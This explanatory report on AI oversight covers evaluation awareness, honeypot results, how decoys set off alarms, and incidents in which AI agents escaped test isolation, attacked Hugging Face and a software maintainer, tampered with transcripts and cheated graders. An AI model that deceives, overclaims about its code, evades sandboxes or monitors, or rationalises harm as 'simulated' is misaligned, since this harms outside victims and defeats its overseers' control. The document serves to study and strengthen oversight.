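*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a small outside study, found a less general improvement in Claude Fable 5.2, another recent Anthropic model. Fable hardly ever seemed to cheat in most of the study's honeypot environments. Its cheating rate averaged about 10% across all of them, while the next-best model, Opus 5.5, cheated about three times as often. But some of Fable's honest-looking answers turned out to misdescribe what its own code did, and it also cheated on an ordinary programming task with an exploitable flaw.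 peralice concluded that Fable lies, overclaims and exploits weak grading about as much as Opus 5.5 does. The work took only a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative, but the pattern is what one would expect if a model had become better at spotting traps without becoming equally trustworthy elsewhere.

Developers can check for this by setting aside some scenarios that resemble nothing in the model's training. If misconduct falls much less in those scenarios than in familiar ones, the main score makes the model look better behaved than it is. Keeping the scenarios out of training takes discipline, because each would also make a useful training example.

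### The test that reached a real software project

On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems. They came from a test of hacking ability in which models had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, AISI had run the test 122 times with several models, and in 10 of those runs an agent had acted against real people and organisations on the live internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of the 10 to Mythos 5, which took the test 43 times. That is 21% of its runs, compared with one in 79 for the other models combined.

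In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The attempt caused no real-world harm, and AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

AISI had designed the test to measure skill, but it ended up testing conduct. Cyber Daily reports that AISI had set up the challenge incorrectly, so that it had no apparent solution, which pushed the models towards more transgressive approaches. AISI had also not told them to avoid manipulating people, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed such an instruction. The test was not safely contained, because AISI had deliberately left internet access on, as was its standard practice at the time, and the safeguards against hacking were off.

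The three incidents in which Anthropic's models hacked real websites came from a different mistake. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a wrong setting had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth incident with the same cause, which the company's first search of its records had missed. After finding it, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found no other case as serious.

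A safe enclosure should therefore not depend on one setting being right. Siren's outer sandbox still contains a model that gets out of the inner one. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes moving the company's high-risk hacking tests to stronger isolation and using a classifier that blocks a flagged action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

### What the replays showed

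In October 2026, AISI published results from rerunning its July test in simulated copies. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5.

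In one of the replays, AISI (2026) found that telling Mythos 5 that its target was a real person with no connection to the test did not lower the rate of attacks. This suggests that the attacks were not caused by an honest mistake about where the model was, since correcting the mistake should have reduced them. It seems more likely that the model was looking for a reason to carry on. Anthropic calls similar behaviour in its own incidents "biased reasoning", according to Security Affairs' *A New Claude‘s Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm*.

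An unavoidable weakness of the replays is that their targets really were simulated, so a model that disbelieved the researchers' statement would have been right. It therefore matters that Järviniemi and colleagues also examined the model's reasons and its answers to direct questions. They recommend that evaluators treat misconduct in a test as important evidence even when the model has written that nothing around it is real. They also warn that invalid justifications could make monitoring harder, since a monitor may accept a claim such as "these accounts are simulated".

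Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were in a test. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the drop in attacks. The answer matters to anyone deploying these models, because only the effects of better training would carry over to real work.

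### Whether models behave better when they suspect a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that somebody is testing it. If this awareness makes models more careful, staged tests understate how often the models would misbehave in real use, and if it makes them reckless, the tests overstate it.

Several findings besides those of *AutoHoney* suggest that awareness of being tested usually makes models more careful. When peralice added one sentence to a honeypot environment saying that it was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%. The same sentence barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. Anthropic's researchers had earlier tried the reverse, altering Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity to make it less aware of being in a test. Hua recounts in *Tim Hua's Shortform* that this sometimes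 led to more misaligned responses.

O'Rahilly takes the opposite view of Claude, saying that other experiments suggest it behaves more responsibly when it thinks a scenario is real, according to a Wired report quoted by Slashdot. One of Anthropic's hacking incidents fits this view. A research model at first believed it was dealing with a simulated internet, then recognised a real company's name and treated that company as out of bounds. Mythos 5's July reasoning about simulated people also fits, although its behaviour in the replays doesn't.

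Both views could be right if the effect depends on what the model thinks the test is for. Fable 5.2 read that the benchmark measured behaviour, so it had reason to think that cheating would count against it. A model in a hacking challenge may think that only a successful hack counts and that nobody real can get hurt, which would remove a reason to behave well. This explanation is untested, but a simple experiment could compare the same scenario under three conditions: the model is told that the test measures conduct, that it measures skill, or nothing about what it measures.

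The latest system card, the report that Anthropic publishes with a new model, shows that awareness is affecting more of its tests. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, examines the card for Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed transcripts from an automated audit, and a judge scored each one from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model had internally treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped a real choice. The results were:

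| Model | Transcripts in which awareness shaped a choice |
|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 32% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

cheema objects that the card offers little or no estimate of how awareness changed the model's behaviour, in size or even in direction. This is a fair criticism. If the model declined to steal a password in those transcripts because it suspected a test, the audit makes it look safer than it is. If it took risks because it thought nothing was real, the audit makes it look worse. Anthropic's own guidelines for Claude ask it to behave the same whether or not it thinks somebody is testing it, so the company has a standard to measure against.

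Developers can also try to make tests harder to recognise, but agents can learn a lot from inside a test. In AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*, a sandboxed agent identified the institute by name, inferred who its operator was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research, despite AISI's initial countermeasures.

Staged tests are more convincing when they copy real work. When AISI passed tasks from real use through its testing software, models could not reliably tell them from the originals. They could still, to some extent, recognise the scenarios AISI had generated to test safety. This is hard to avoid, because an unusually good opportunity to misbehave is suspicious. Connecting a test to the real internet would make it more convincing, but AISI's July test shows that doing so carries risks.

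### What a clean result supports

Suppose a developer runs 1,700 staged tests and the model behaves in every one. If its true rate of misconduct is r and the runs are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − r)¹⁷⁰⁰. That chance is 5% when

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/1700) ≈ 0.18%

A model with a higher rate than this would produce a clean result less than one time in twenty, so the developer can say with 95% confidence that the rate is at most 0.18%. A good approximation for any large number of clean runs, n, is 3/n. In ten million runs like the tests, a rate of 0.18% means about 17,600 cases of misconduct:

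| Clean test runs | Upper limit on the rate (95% confidence) | Cases this allows in ten million runs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 295,000 |
| 1,700 | 0.18% | 17,600 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 |
| 30 million | 0.00001% | 1 |

The limit is too strict on the model if temptation is rarer in real use than in the tests. If only one real session in 1,000 offers an opportunity like those in the tests, ten million sessions contain 10,000 opportunities, and the same limit allows about 18 cases. Anthropic likewise stresses that Siren's results do not estimate how often escapes happen in practice.

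The limit is too low if the runs are alike. Siren's scenarios share 26 sandboxes. If a model always behaved the same way in every scenario that uses a given sandbox, 1,700 clean runs would amount to only 26 independent ones, and the limit would rise from 0.18% to 11%. For a real model, the limit is somewhere in between. A developer with time for more tests would therefore often learn more from building new kinds of sandbox than from adding tasks to the old ones.

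Evaluation awareness can weaken the result slightly or invalidate it. Suppose the system card's figure applies here, and the model recognises a random 43% of the runs as tests and always behaves well in them. The developer can still use the other 969 runs to put an upper limit of 0.31% on the rate of misconduct in situations the model thinks are real. But if the model recognises every test that contains a serious temptation, the runs don't show how it would act when it thought such a temptation was real, so the developer can't put any limit on that rate.

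A clean result can slightly increase a developer's suspicion that a model is behaving well only because it recognises the tests. Suppose the developer starts by thinking there is an 80% chance that the model is trustworthy, a 10% chance that it is careless and misbehaves in 1% of tempting situations, and a 10% chance that it is careful, recognises every test and waits to misbehave. A careless model has less than a one in ten million chance of getting through 1,700 runs without misbehaving, so a clean result almost rules out that possibility. The chance that the model is trustworthy rises from 80% to 89%, and the chance that it is careful and waiting rises from 10% to 11%.

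AISI tested three Anthropic models, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Opus 4.5, and found no sabotage of research, which it called encouraging initial evidence. It added that a sophisticated model might commit sabotage only when confident of success, and that its method might not catch this. A test designer can try to make the model more confident, for instance by letting it discover that the monitoring program has apparently crashed, but a model that is good at recognising tests may find that suspicious too.

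## Acting on the first catch

A detection ends an attempt only if a person or a program stops the attacker in time. On 27 June 2026, a security tool at OpenAI raised an alarm about AI agents scanning the company's research network during a test of hacking ability. OpenAI says its staff traced the alarm to the test and advised that there was no need to stop it. The test went on, and two weeks later agents taking it broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

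### The order of response

Suppose the billing agent tries a decoy login. The company's response has six steps:

1. **Halt the action.** A program pauses the session and disables the passwords the agent has used. This happens before anyone knows whether the alarm is real, because the agent may need only minutes to finish.
2. **Preserve the records.** The company copies the conversation, logs and files to a place the agent cannot reach, and keeps the decoy as evidence.
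3. **Establish whether the alarm is real.** A reviewer checks whether an instruction or a legitimate program led the agent to the decoy.
4. **Decide how far the halt extends.** It can cover one session, every agent in one deployment, or every copy of the model.
5. **Investigate.** The company finds out what else the agent did, what it left behind and why it acted.
6. **Set conditions for restarting.** The company writes them down and names the person who decides whether the agent has met them.

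Records need protection because an agent may try to change them. OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research to study the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that at least 20% of the agents in their data showed a clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained actions that an agent had successfully disguised, all on a small scale. OpenAI maintains that none of the attempts it saw altered the logs that its monitors read. Stoll's printers are still a good model because the intruder could not reach them.

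Investigators also need tools that will analyse the evidence. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), commercial AI models refused to analyse the attack because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company instead ran a freely downloadable model on its own computers, and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. It advises other companies to choose such a model before they need it.

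### The shutdown threshold

Let p be the probability that an alarm is real, C the cost of a needless halt, and H the harm that a halt would prevent if the alarm is real. Carrying on costs pH on average, while halting costs (1 − p)C. Halting is therefore cheaper when

pH > (1 − p)C

which rearranges to

p > C / (C + H)

H includes only the harm that the halt can still prevent. Once the billing agent has sent the customer database to an outside machine, stopping it prevents only what it would have done next.

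**Pausing a session.** Suppose a needless pause costs the company $50 in delayed work and a reviewer's time, and a justified one prevents $2,000 of harm on average. The threshold is 50/2,050, or 2.4%. Holding a single action while a second monitor reads it costs only about $1, which lowers the threshold to 0.05%. With the alarms from the earlier example, the company should respond as follows:

| Source of the alarm | Chance that it is real | Hold the action? | Pause the session? |
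|---|---|---|---|
| First monitor | 0.9% | Yes | No |
| Both monitors | 45% | Yes | Yes |
| Decoy | 98% | Yes | Yes |

Pausing a session at every flag from the first monitor would cost $50,000 a day in needless pauses and prevent only $18,000 of harm. But if the flagged action could delete the company's only backups, a $10 million loss, the threshold for pausing would fall to a 0.0005% chance of harm, and the first monitor's flag would be more than enough to justify a pause.

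**Withdrawing a model.** After the decoy alarm, the probability that one copy of the model misbehaved is 98%, but the decision to withdraw the model depends on the probability that other copies would cause serious harm. Suppose the company thinks that 5% of such incidents reveal a dangerous tendency in the model, and that the rest have a local cause such as a misleading instruction. The probability of serious harm from other copies is then 0.98 × 0.05, or 4.9%. If a needless withdrawal costs $2 million and a justified one prevents $20 million of harm, withdrawal is worthwhile only if that probability exceeds 9.1%, so the company should not withdraw the model yet.

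The company can still take a cheaper precaution. Suppose that removing every copy's access to the password store costs $100,000 and would prevent half of the harm. The threshold for this is 1%, so the company should do it at once. It then reruns the session in a simulation of its systems, and most copies of the model try the decoy login again. If this result is ten times as likely from a model with the dangerous tendency as from one without it, the probability that the model has the tendency rises from 4.9% to 34%. Withdrawing the model would now prevent the remaining $10 million of harm for an extra $1.9 million. That gives a threshold of 16%, so the company should withdraw it.

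A program can safely make halts that cause little disruption and can be reversed, such as holding an action, pausing a session, disabling a password or refusing a request that contains a honeytoken. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Hack was Cheap Persistence at Work* recommends automation where delay is harmful and mistakes are limited or reversible, and human judgement where a halt could seriously disrupt the business. Recorded Future sells such automation, but the division is sensible. If a program could withdraw the whole service, anyone who learned how to set off the alarm could shut it down. But no customer depends on an internal test, so a program could stop a whole test with little disruption.

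### Grafana Labs, April 2025

On Saturday 26 April 2025, an intruder exploited a badly configured program that the software company Grafana Labs used to process proposed code changes. The intruder submitted malicious code, the program ran it, and the code copied out passwords and keys. One of these was a decoy key for Amazon's cloud service. The intruder then used a program called TruffleHog to check which keys worked. When it tried the decoy key, Grafana's security team received an alert.

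Grafana Labs' *Canary tokens* (2025) confirms that the decoy was the "primary signal" of the intrusion, and reports that staff contained it within minutes. The decoy worked because Grafana had paid for a version of these keys that TruffleHog could not recognise. TruffleHog recognises the free version without trying it, so a free key would not have set off an alarm. Grafana had also planted separate decoys in different places, so the alert revealed where the intruder had got in.

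According to Grafana Labs' review, *Grafana security update* (2025), staff in several time zones then disabled passwords, access and automated programs, and paused all software releases. The pause delayed the company's announcement because Grafana publishes its website through the same system, and someone had to post the announcement by hand the next day. Grafana restored its automation only after replacing every password and key and running three scanning programs. It also checked every change to its code, and closed the investigation on 12 May without finding any altered code or access to production systems.

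The catch came early, but the intruder had already stolen the keys. Wiz's *Grafana GitHub Action attempted supply chain attack* reports that the intruder used some of them to enter four private code repositories. The intruder also deleted material to hide the attack, which is a good reason to preserve records early.

A later attack on Grafana shows why a complete response matters. According to Grafana Labs (2026), a criminal group downloaded the company's code in May 2026 and demanded a ransom. Gridinsoft's *Grafana Says Missed Token Let Attackers Copy Private Repos* attributes the theft to one access token the company had missed. It advises companies to treat every token an intruder could have reached as suspect until they have shown it is safe.

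### Hugging Face, July 2026

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model has to exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had meant to keep them apart from each other and from the internet. The agents got round both restrictions through Artifactory, a store of software packages that they were allowed to use, which they turned into a message board. The main events, mostly from OpenAI's account, were:

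| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Left each other messages and reached the internet | A team at OpenAI noticed, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board |
| 27 June | Scanned the research network | Staff let the test continue |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded Artifactory, after taking administrator control of it | OpenAI took it offline and rebuilt it, then resumed testing on 7 July |
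| 8 July | Reached the internet again and started a new message board | None |
| 11 July | Ran commands on Hugging Face's servers | Hugging Face's systems raised alerts, but nobody acted in time |
| 13 July | Copied Hugging Face's private code | Hugging Face cut off access |
| 19 July | Took control of part of OpenAI's own network | An alarm sounded at 12:03 UTC, and staff began stopping the tests at 17:37 |
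| 20 July | | OpenAI connected its agents to the attack and blocked the test |
| 23–29 July | | OpenAI shut down the whole family of research models |

Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions that the agents took between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*). The agents spent about two and a half of those four and a half days inside Hugging Face's systems (Dubach, *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*). On 11 July alone they took 7,677 actions (noze, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*), an average of more than five a minute. Most of the agents' actions failed, but a failure had almost no consequence for them.

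Sources disagree on why Hugging Face responded late. Recorded Future writes that the company's AI system combined the separate alerts into one warning, but that the warning was not ranked serious enough to wake anyone in time. According to noze, nothing combined the alerts during the attack. Hugging Face wrote in its disclosure that the combined alerts revealed the attack, which favours Recorded Future's version. Both sources report that the system rated the alerts too low. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

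Both attacks happened on a Saturday, and both companies had an alarm. Grafana's alarm had almost no innocent explanation and went straight to people who were awake. Hugging Face had to piece together weaker evidence, and the agents there had time to find new routes. The comparison supports using decoys, but it covers only two cases, and Grafana faced a much smaller attack.

OpenAI also responded too narrowly on 5 July. It repaired Artifactory but put agents back into the same test, and they reached the internet within about a day of the test resuming. It responded too slowly to the alarm on 19 July. In the five and a half hours before staff began stopping the tests, agents read 956 stored secrets, took full control of a machine outside their enclosure and created an administrator account. A program that paused the test at 12:03 could have prevented all three.

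An investigation should also look for what an agent has left behind. On 19 July, some of the agents ran on a different research model, and they regained administrator access with material that earlier agents had left in Artifactory. Halting every copy of the first model would not have removed that material.

OpenAI's current monitoring reads models' written reasoning. The company concludes that this monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in if it had covered the test. This is plausible, but OpenAI had improved its monitors with the benefit of hindsight. Staff would also have had to respond differently than they did on 27 June for an earlier alert to help.

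### Restarting after an alarm

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom worries that developers would tire of interruptions and weaken their tripwires. This applies particularly to restarts, because a shutdown does not change what the system was trying to do. If developers restart the system without finding out why it set off the tripwire, it is likely to do so again, or to reach the same goal by a route that has no tripwire. After several interruptions, the tripwire looks like the problem, and loosening it is the quickest way to get back to work.

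OpenAI's restart on 7 July fits the first part of this argument. The company had closed the route it knew about, but the people in charge did not yet understand what the agents had been doing on the message board. A restart should therefore require an explanation of the behaviour as well as a repair. Before restarting the billing agent, the company running it could require an explanation that accounts for the whole record, new passwords wherever the agent had been, and a set of replays in which the agent leaves the decoy alone. The replays are the weakest of these requirements because the agent may recognise them.

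After the attack, OpenAI adopted stricter conditions. It now approves each type of work separately, limits network access, and requires monitoring.

### Why retraining can hide the problem

Training a model to stop misbehaving may instead teach it to avoid detection. Suppose the company penalises the billing agent in training whenever it tries a decoy login, and the alarms stop. The agent might have lost its tendency to take passwords, or it might have learned to tell decoys from real passwords and still take the real ones. Training favours both changes equally because both avoid the penalty.

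If the alarm stays silent after training, the agent may have stopped misbehaving, or it may only have learned to recognise decoys and avoid setting off the alarm. In that second case, the training has weakened the company's protection. Experiments with language models have produced both outcomes. Training against a monitor sometimes removed misconduct and sometimes taught the model to conceal it.

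The agents in the Hugging Face attack reacted similarly to a check that did not exist. Within hours of setting up their message board, they worked out how to produce the answers their tests required. But they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers they had not earned. They spent days looking for ways to make the cheating look legitimate instead of giving it up. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort, because the agents hoped to learn there how the scorer worked.

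As with test scenarios, the company can reduce the risk by keeping some alarms out of training. It could train the agent on decoy logins, for example, and use the tripwire on large database requests only to measure the result. If the agent stops setting off both alarms, its behaviour has probably changed more generally.

A developer can also remove the cause of the behaviour it caught. ExploitGym had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes training models to recognise a broken task and stop safely. This gives an agent an acceptable alternative to cheating, whereas a penalty for attacking Hugging Face would only have discouraged one way of cheating.

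A company that can't tell whether retraining has worked may still want to use the model. A research programme called AI control studies how to get useful work from models safely even if they are trying to evade oversight. Its researchers design restrictions and monitoring, and test these against models that are trying to defeat them.

### Whether a developer would stop a valuable model

OpenAI eventually paused a major stage of training for its latest models intended for release. On 26 August, its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold, at what it called significant cost. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that the company also deactivated and encrypted the research model behind most of the attack.

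This is good evidence that a developer will make large sacrifices after its agents have publicly attacked another company. It is much weaker evidence of how a developer will respond to a first catch, since OpenAI had continued after the alarm in June and restarted two days after finding the compromise in July. OpenAI also did not withdraw a major product. It had never intended to release the research model, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part in the attack, was still on sale when the company published its findings. OpenAI had some reason to treat the two models differently, because it found that the instructions and controls in its products could make such attacks more than a hundred times rarer.

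Commercial pressure can raise the shutdown threshold by making withdrawal more expensive or by leading a company to ignore harm to other people. In the example, withdrawing the model cost $2 million and could prevent $20 million of harm, so the threshold was 9.1%. If the model earned so much that withdrawal would cost $200 million, the threshold would be 91%. If withdrawal still cost $2 million, but the company bore only a tenth of the harm itself and ignored the rest, the threshold would be 50%. Hugging Face and its staff had to deal with much of the damage from OpenAI's test. Schneier asks why the authorities are not charging OpenAI under American computer-crime law. Legal liability would make a developer count more of the harm it causes, and so stop sooner.

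Ambiguous evidence makes it easier to keep using a model. OpenAI's agents were trying to pass a test, not to damage Hugging Face, and many of them had impossible tasks. Some refused to take part in the attack. But more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board while the attack was growing soon joined it, and Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. A developer can emphasise the impossible tasks to justify keeping the model in use, or the agents' reasoning to justify withdrawing it. This dispute matters little to the decision to halt immediately, because H is the same whether an agent steals data out of malice or to improve its score.

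Committing to a rule before money is at stake can settle some of these arguments. Under OpenAI's new rule for the most severe alerts, responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, which reverses the burden of proof. On 27 June, staff had confirmed that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way into the network, so the rule would have required a pause if the alert had been classed as that severe.

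An agent can still do a lot in thirty minutes. On 11 July, an agent uploaded a malicious file to Hugging Face at 04:35 UTC, and Hugging Face's secret keys were on the message board by 05:04. OpenAI is working on a system that would end a test if staff do not answer an alert quickly, and eventually aims to shut down severe cases without waiting for anyone.

The rule is also limited to pausing an activity, not withdrawing a model, and OpenAI itself decides which alerts are severe and which are false. The company has promised clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. Those decisions would be more credible if the people making them were not responsible for the release date. A stronger commitment would specify in advance what evidence leads to a suspension. For example, a confirmed theft by one copy would suspend every copy with similar access.

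Outside auditors can check whether a developer keeps such promises, if they have enough access. Wijk and colleagues took no payment from OpenAI and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. But they spent only six days at the company, focused on the week of the attack, and did not examine OpenAI's own investigation or its planned remedies. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from their report, although they said nothing important to their conclusions was missing except where noted. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents misbehaved at major developers. METR wants outsiders to lead or review investigations of the worst ones, with permission to run the models and study their training data.

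Such an investigation begins after the damage is done, so it cannot make a developer stop in time. Developers could involve auditors earlier by automatically sending them every severe alert, along with what staff decided and why. Somebody outside OpenAI would then have known on 27 June that the test was still running.

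## Testing whether the alarms and the reviewers work

When an alarm is silent, the log doesn't show whether the model is behaving or the alarm is broken. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic had a broken alarm for eleven months. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that stop its models from helping with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors gave feedback on the models. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. Anthropic later had a model search the transcripts, and staff who read a selection of the flagged ones found no clearly concerning misuse.

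One forbidden question from a contractor's account would probably have revealed the fault. Testing the classifiers from an ordinary customer's account would not have, because the fault affected only the contractors' platforms. Overseers therefore need to test an alarm on every route it is supposed to cover, and to keep testing it. If an alarm can break at any time, it stays broken for an average of half the interval between tests before anyone finds out, or about 15 days with monthly tests and three and a half days with weekly ones.

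An alarm can also run and still detect nothing. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) describes a trial on 120 sets of made-up financial documents, 100 of which contained one planted error each. The monitoring signals for those 100 were statistically indistinguishable from those for the clean sets. The researchers discovered this only because they knew where the errors were.

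### People miss what they rarely see

Many alarms depend on a person recognising misconduct, and people are bad at finding things that rarely appear. In 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tested this with simulated baggage scans. People missed 7% of the targets when half the scans contained one, but 30% when only 1% of the scans did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

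*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. Professional radiologists and airport screeners were about as susceptible as novices. Smaller studies reported larger effects, so the average may be exaggerated.

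Most attempts to correct the problem have failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several, including showing searchers which parts of an image they have not looked at and making them wait before they answer. Adding known targets works better. Becker and colleagues gave students 250 images, 10% of which contained a target, and mixed in 50 more that all contained one. After each extra image, the students learned where the target was. This helped them find more of the targets in the original 250 images without raising more false alarms.

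The benefit did not extend to other kinds of target. In a second experiment, students looked for two letters, T and O. When all the extra images contained the same letter, students became better at finding that letter but not the other. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserted cases did not improve detection over the simpler method of having two people read each scan.

Caruso and colleagues report that immediate feedback on every image makes people miss more rare targets. This is probably because nearly all the feedback confirms that nothing was there. Overseers should therefore give immediate feedback only on inserted cases, as Becker and colleagues did.

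Adding reviewers can lead to more missed cases if they decide by majority vote. If each of seven reviewers independently misses 60% of rare cases, the majority misses 71%. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect among students looking for cancerous cells, which appeared in 10% of the images. Individual students missed about half of these cells, and groups of seven missed slightly more.

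In a field experiment with 290 people on a medical labelling platform, Epping and colleagues kept cancerous cells at 20% of the unlabelled images and varied their share of the images with known answers. Raising that share from 20% to 50% reduced misses but increased false alarms. Misses also fell, with fewer false alarms, when people gave a probability instead of a yes or no and the researchers used the known images to correct the group's average, which tended to be too low. With this method, groups missed about 9% of cancerous cells, compared with 28% when they voted yes or no, and wrongly flagged about 3% of healthy ones.

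For the company with the billing agent, the danger is greatest in random reviews. Nearly half of the alarms that pass both monitors are real, so the people who read them see misconduct often. But if one case in 100,000 is dishonest, a team that reviews 125 random cases a day will see a dishonest one about once every 800 days.

### False weapons and undercover inspectors

Airports already insert known cases into screeners' work. A *threat image projection* system adds a picture of a gun or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. If the screener reports it, the system immediately reveals that the image was fake. Becker and colleagues describe an American rule requiring further training for screeners whose monthly score falls below a set standard. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) report in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that many countries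 require such systems. They warn that some of the images look unrealistic, which could make the systems less effective.

A projected image tests the person at the screen, while a *covert test*, in which an inspector tries to carry a fake weapon through the checkpoint, also tests the machines and the procedures. Results in the United States were much worse than routine screening would suggest. *TSA Failures Point to Need for Private Airport Security* (Inserra, 2015) cites an ABC News report that the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs American checkpoints, failed to stop undercover agents in 67 of 70 attempts in 2015. Two years later, *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports* (Kerley and Cook, 2017) quoted a source who said that a failure rate of 80% was "in the ballpark".

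The exact 2017 results are secret, but a public summary by the inspector general of Homeland Security, the TSA's parent department, reports weaknesses in the screeners' performance, the equipment and the procedures (DHS OIG, 2017). Better training for screeners would have fixed only the first.

The inspector general's independence from the TSA's managers matters because the TSA's own tests had problems too. *Aviation Security*, a 2019 report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, notes that the TSA found deficiencies in its covert testing process in 2015. The auditors also criticised the TSA for being slow to fix the weaknesses that tests revealed.

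### Measurements on reviewers of AI

Studies have begun to apply the same kind of test to people who oversee AI agents. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a fault that the automatic checks did not detect. Participants corrected 28 of these 71 faults (39%), even though the faults were common and the instructions had warned that the checks were incomplete.

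Participants' confidence did not indicate whether they had missed a fault. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the tasks where they left the fault in place. The time they spent was a better indicator, at 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they found the fault and 5.8 minutes on the others. People who knew the programming language better found more faults, but people who used AI agents more often did not find more.

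Participants corrected 12 of 24 hidden faults when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so the evidence is weak, but it is a reason to spread inserted cases across the week. Participants also improved from 28% in the first half of the study to 51% in the second, after seeing which of their earlier solutions had failed, though practice may account for some of the improvement.

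AI reviewers can also check less carefully when told that errors are rare. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) had a Claude model check 40 financial briefs with nine figures each. Twelve of the briefs contained a wrong figure. The model checked thoroughly and corrected all 12 when the instructions gave the true error rate of 30%. When they gave a rate of 3%, it checked about seven fewer figures per brief and missed nine of the 12. Adding a warning to treat the stated rate as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of the 40 reviews with this warning, the model called the rate unverified and then checked nothing.

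The instructions also gave the costs of checking and of mistakes, so the model was partly doing the arithmetic they implied. Many monitors work under similar instructions. A company that tells its monitor misconduct is very rare may be lowering the monitor's catch rate, so it should test the monitor with the exact instructions it uses in real work.

Two other studies show what a single catch rate can conceal:

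- **The kind of misconduct.** In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.5 found 80% of the numerical errors that researchers had inserted into scientific papers, but only 22% of the faulty citations.
- **The timing.** *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) tested monitors on harmful tasks that somebody had split into innocent-looking parts. The first flag fell within the harmful stretch of the record in only 33% to 50% of cases.

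### A testing routine

The company with the billing agent could combine these methods as follows:

1. **Insert known misconduct into the review stream.** Test writers copy real cases and edit in a false refund or a hidden sheet of customer records. Seven a day among 125 random reviews would make about 5% of what reviewers see dishonest, and would take them about two hours and twenty minutes.
2. **Trigger every decoy on a schedule.** A tester tries the fake login from an account with the agent's permissions, because an administrator's account might bypass the part that is broken. The tester does the same for each tripwire and each kind of account.
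3. **Time the whole response.** The clock starts at the forbidden event and stops when the agent can no longer act. Some drills take place at night and at weekends.
4. **Keep test writers and reviewers apart.** Reviewers should not know how many cases to expect or what they look like. The people who build the monitors should not write the cases either, since they would tend to overlook the same things in both.
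5. **Repair and retest.** A failed drill counts as closed only when the same drill succeeds.

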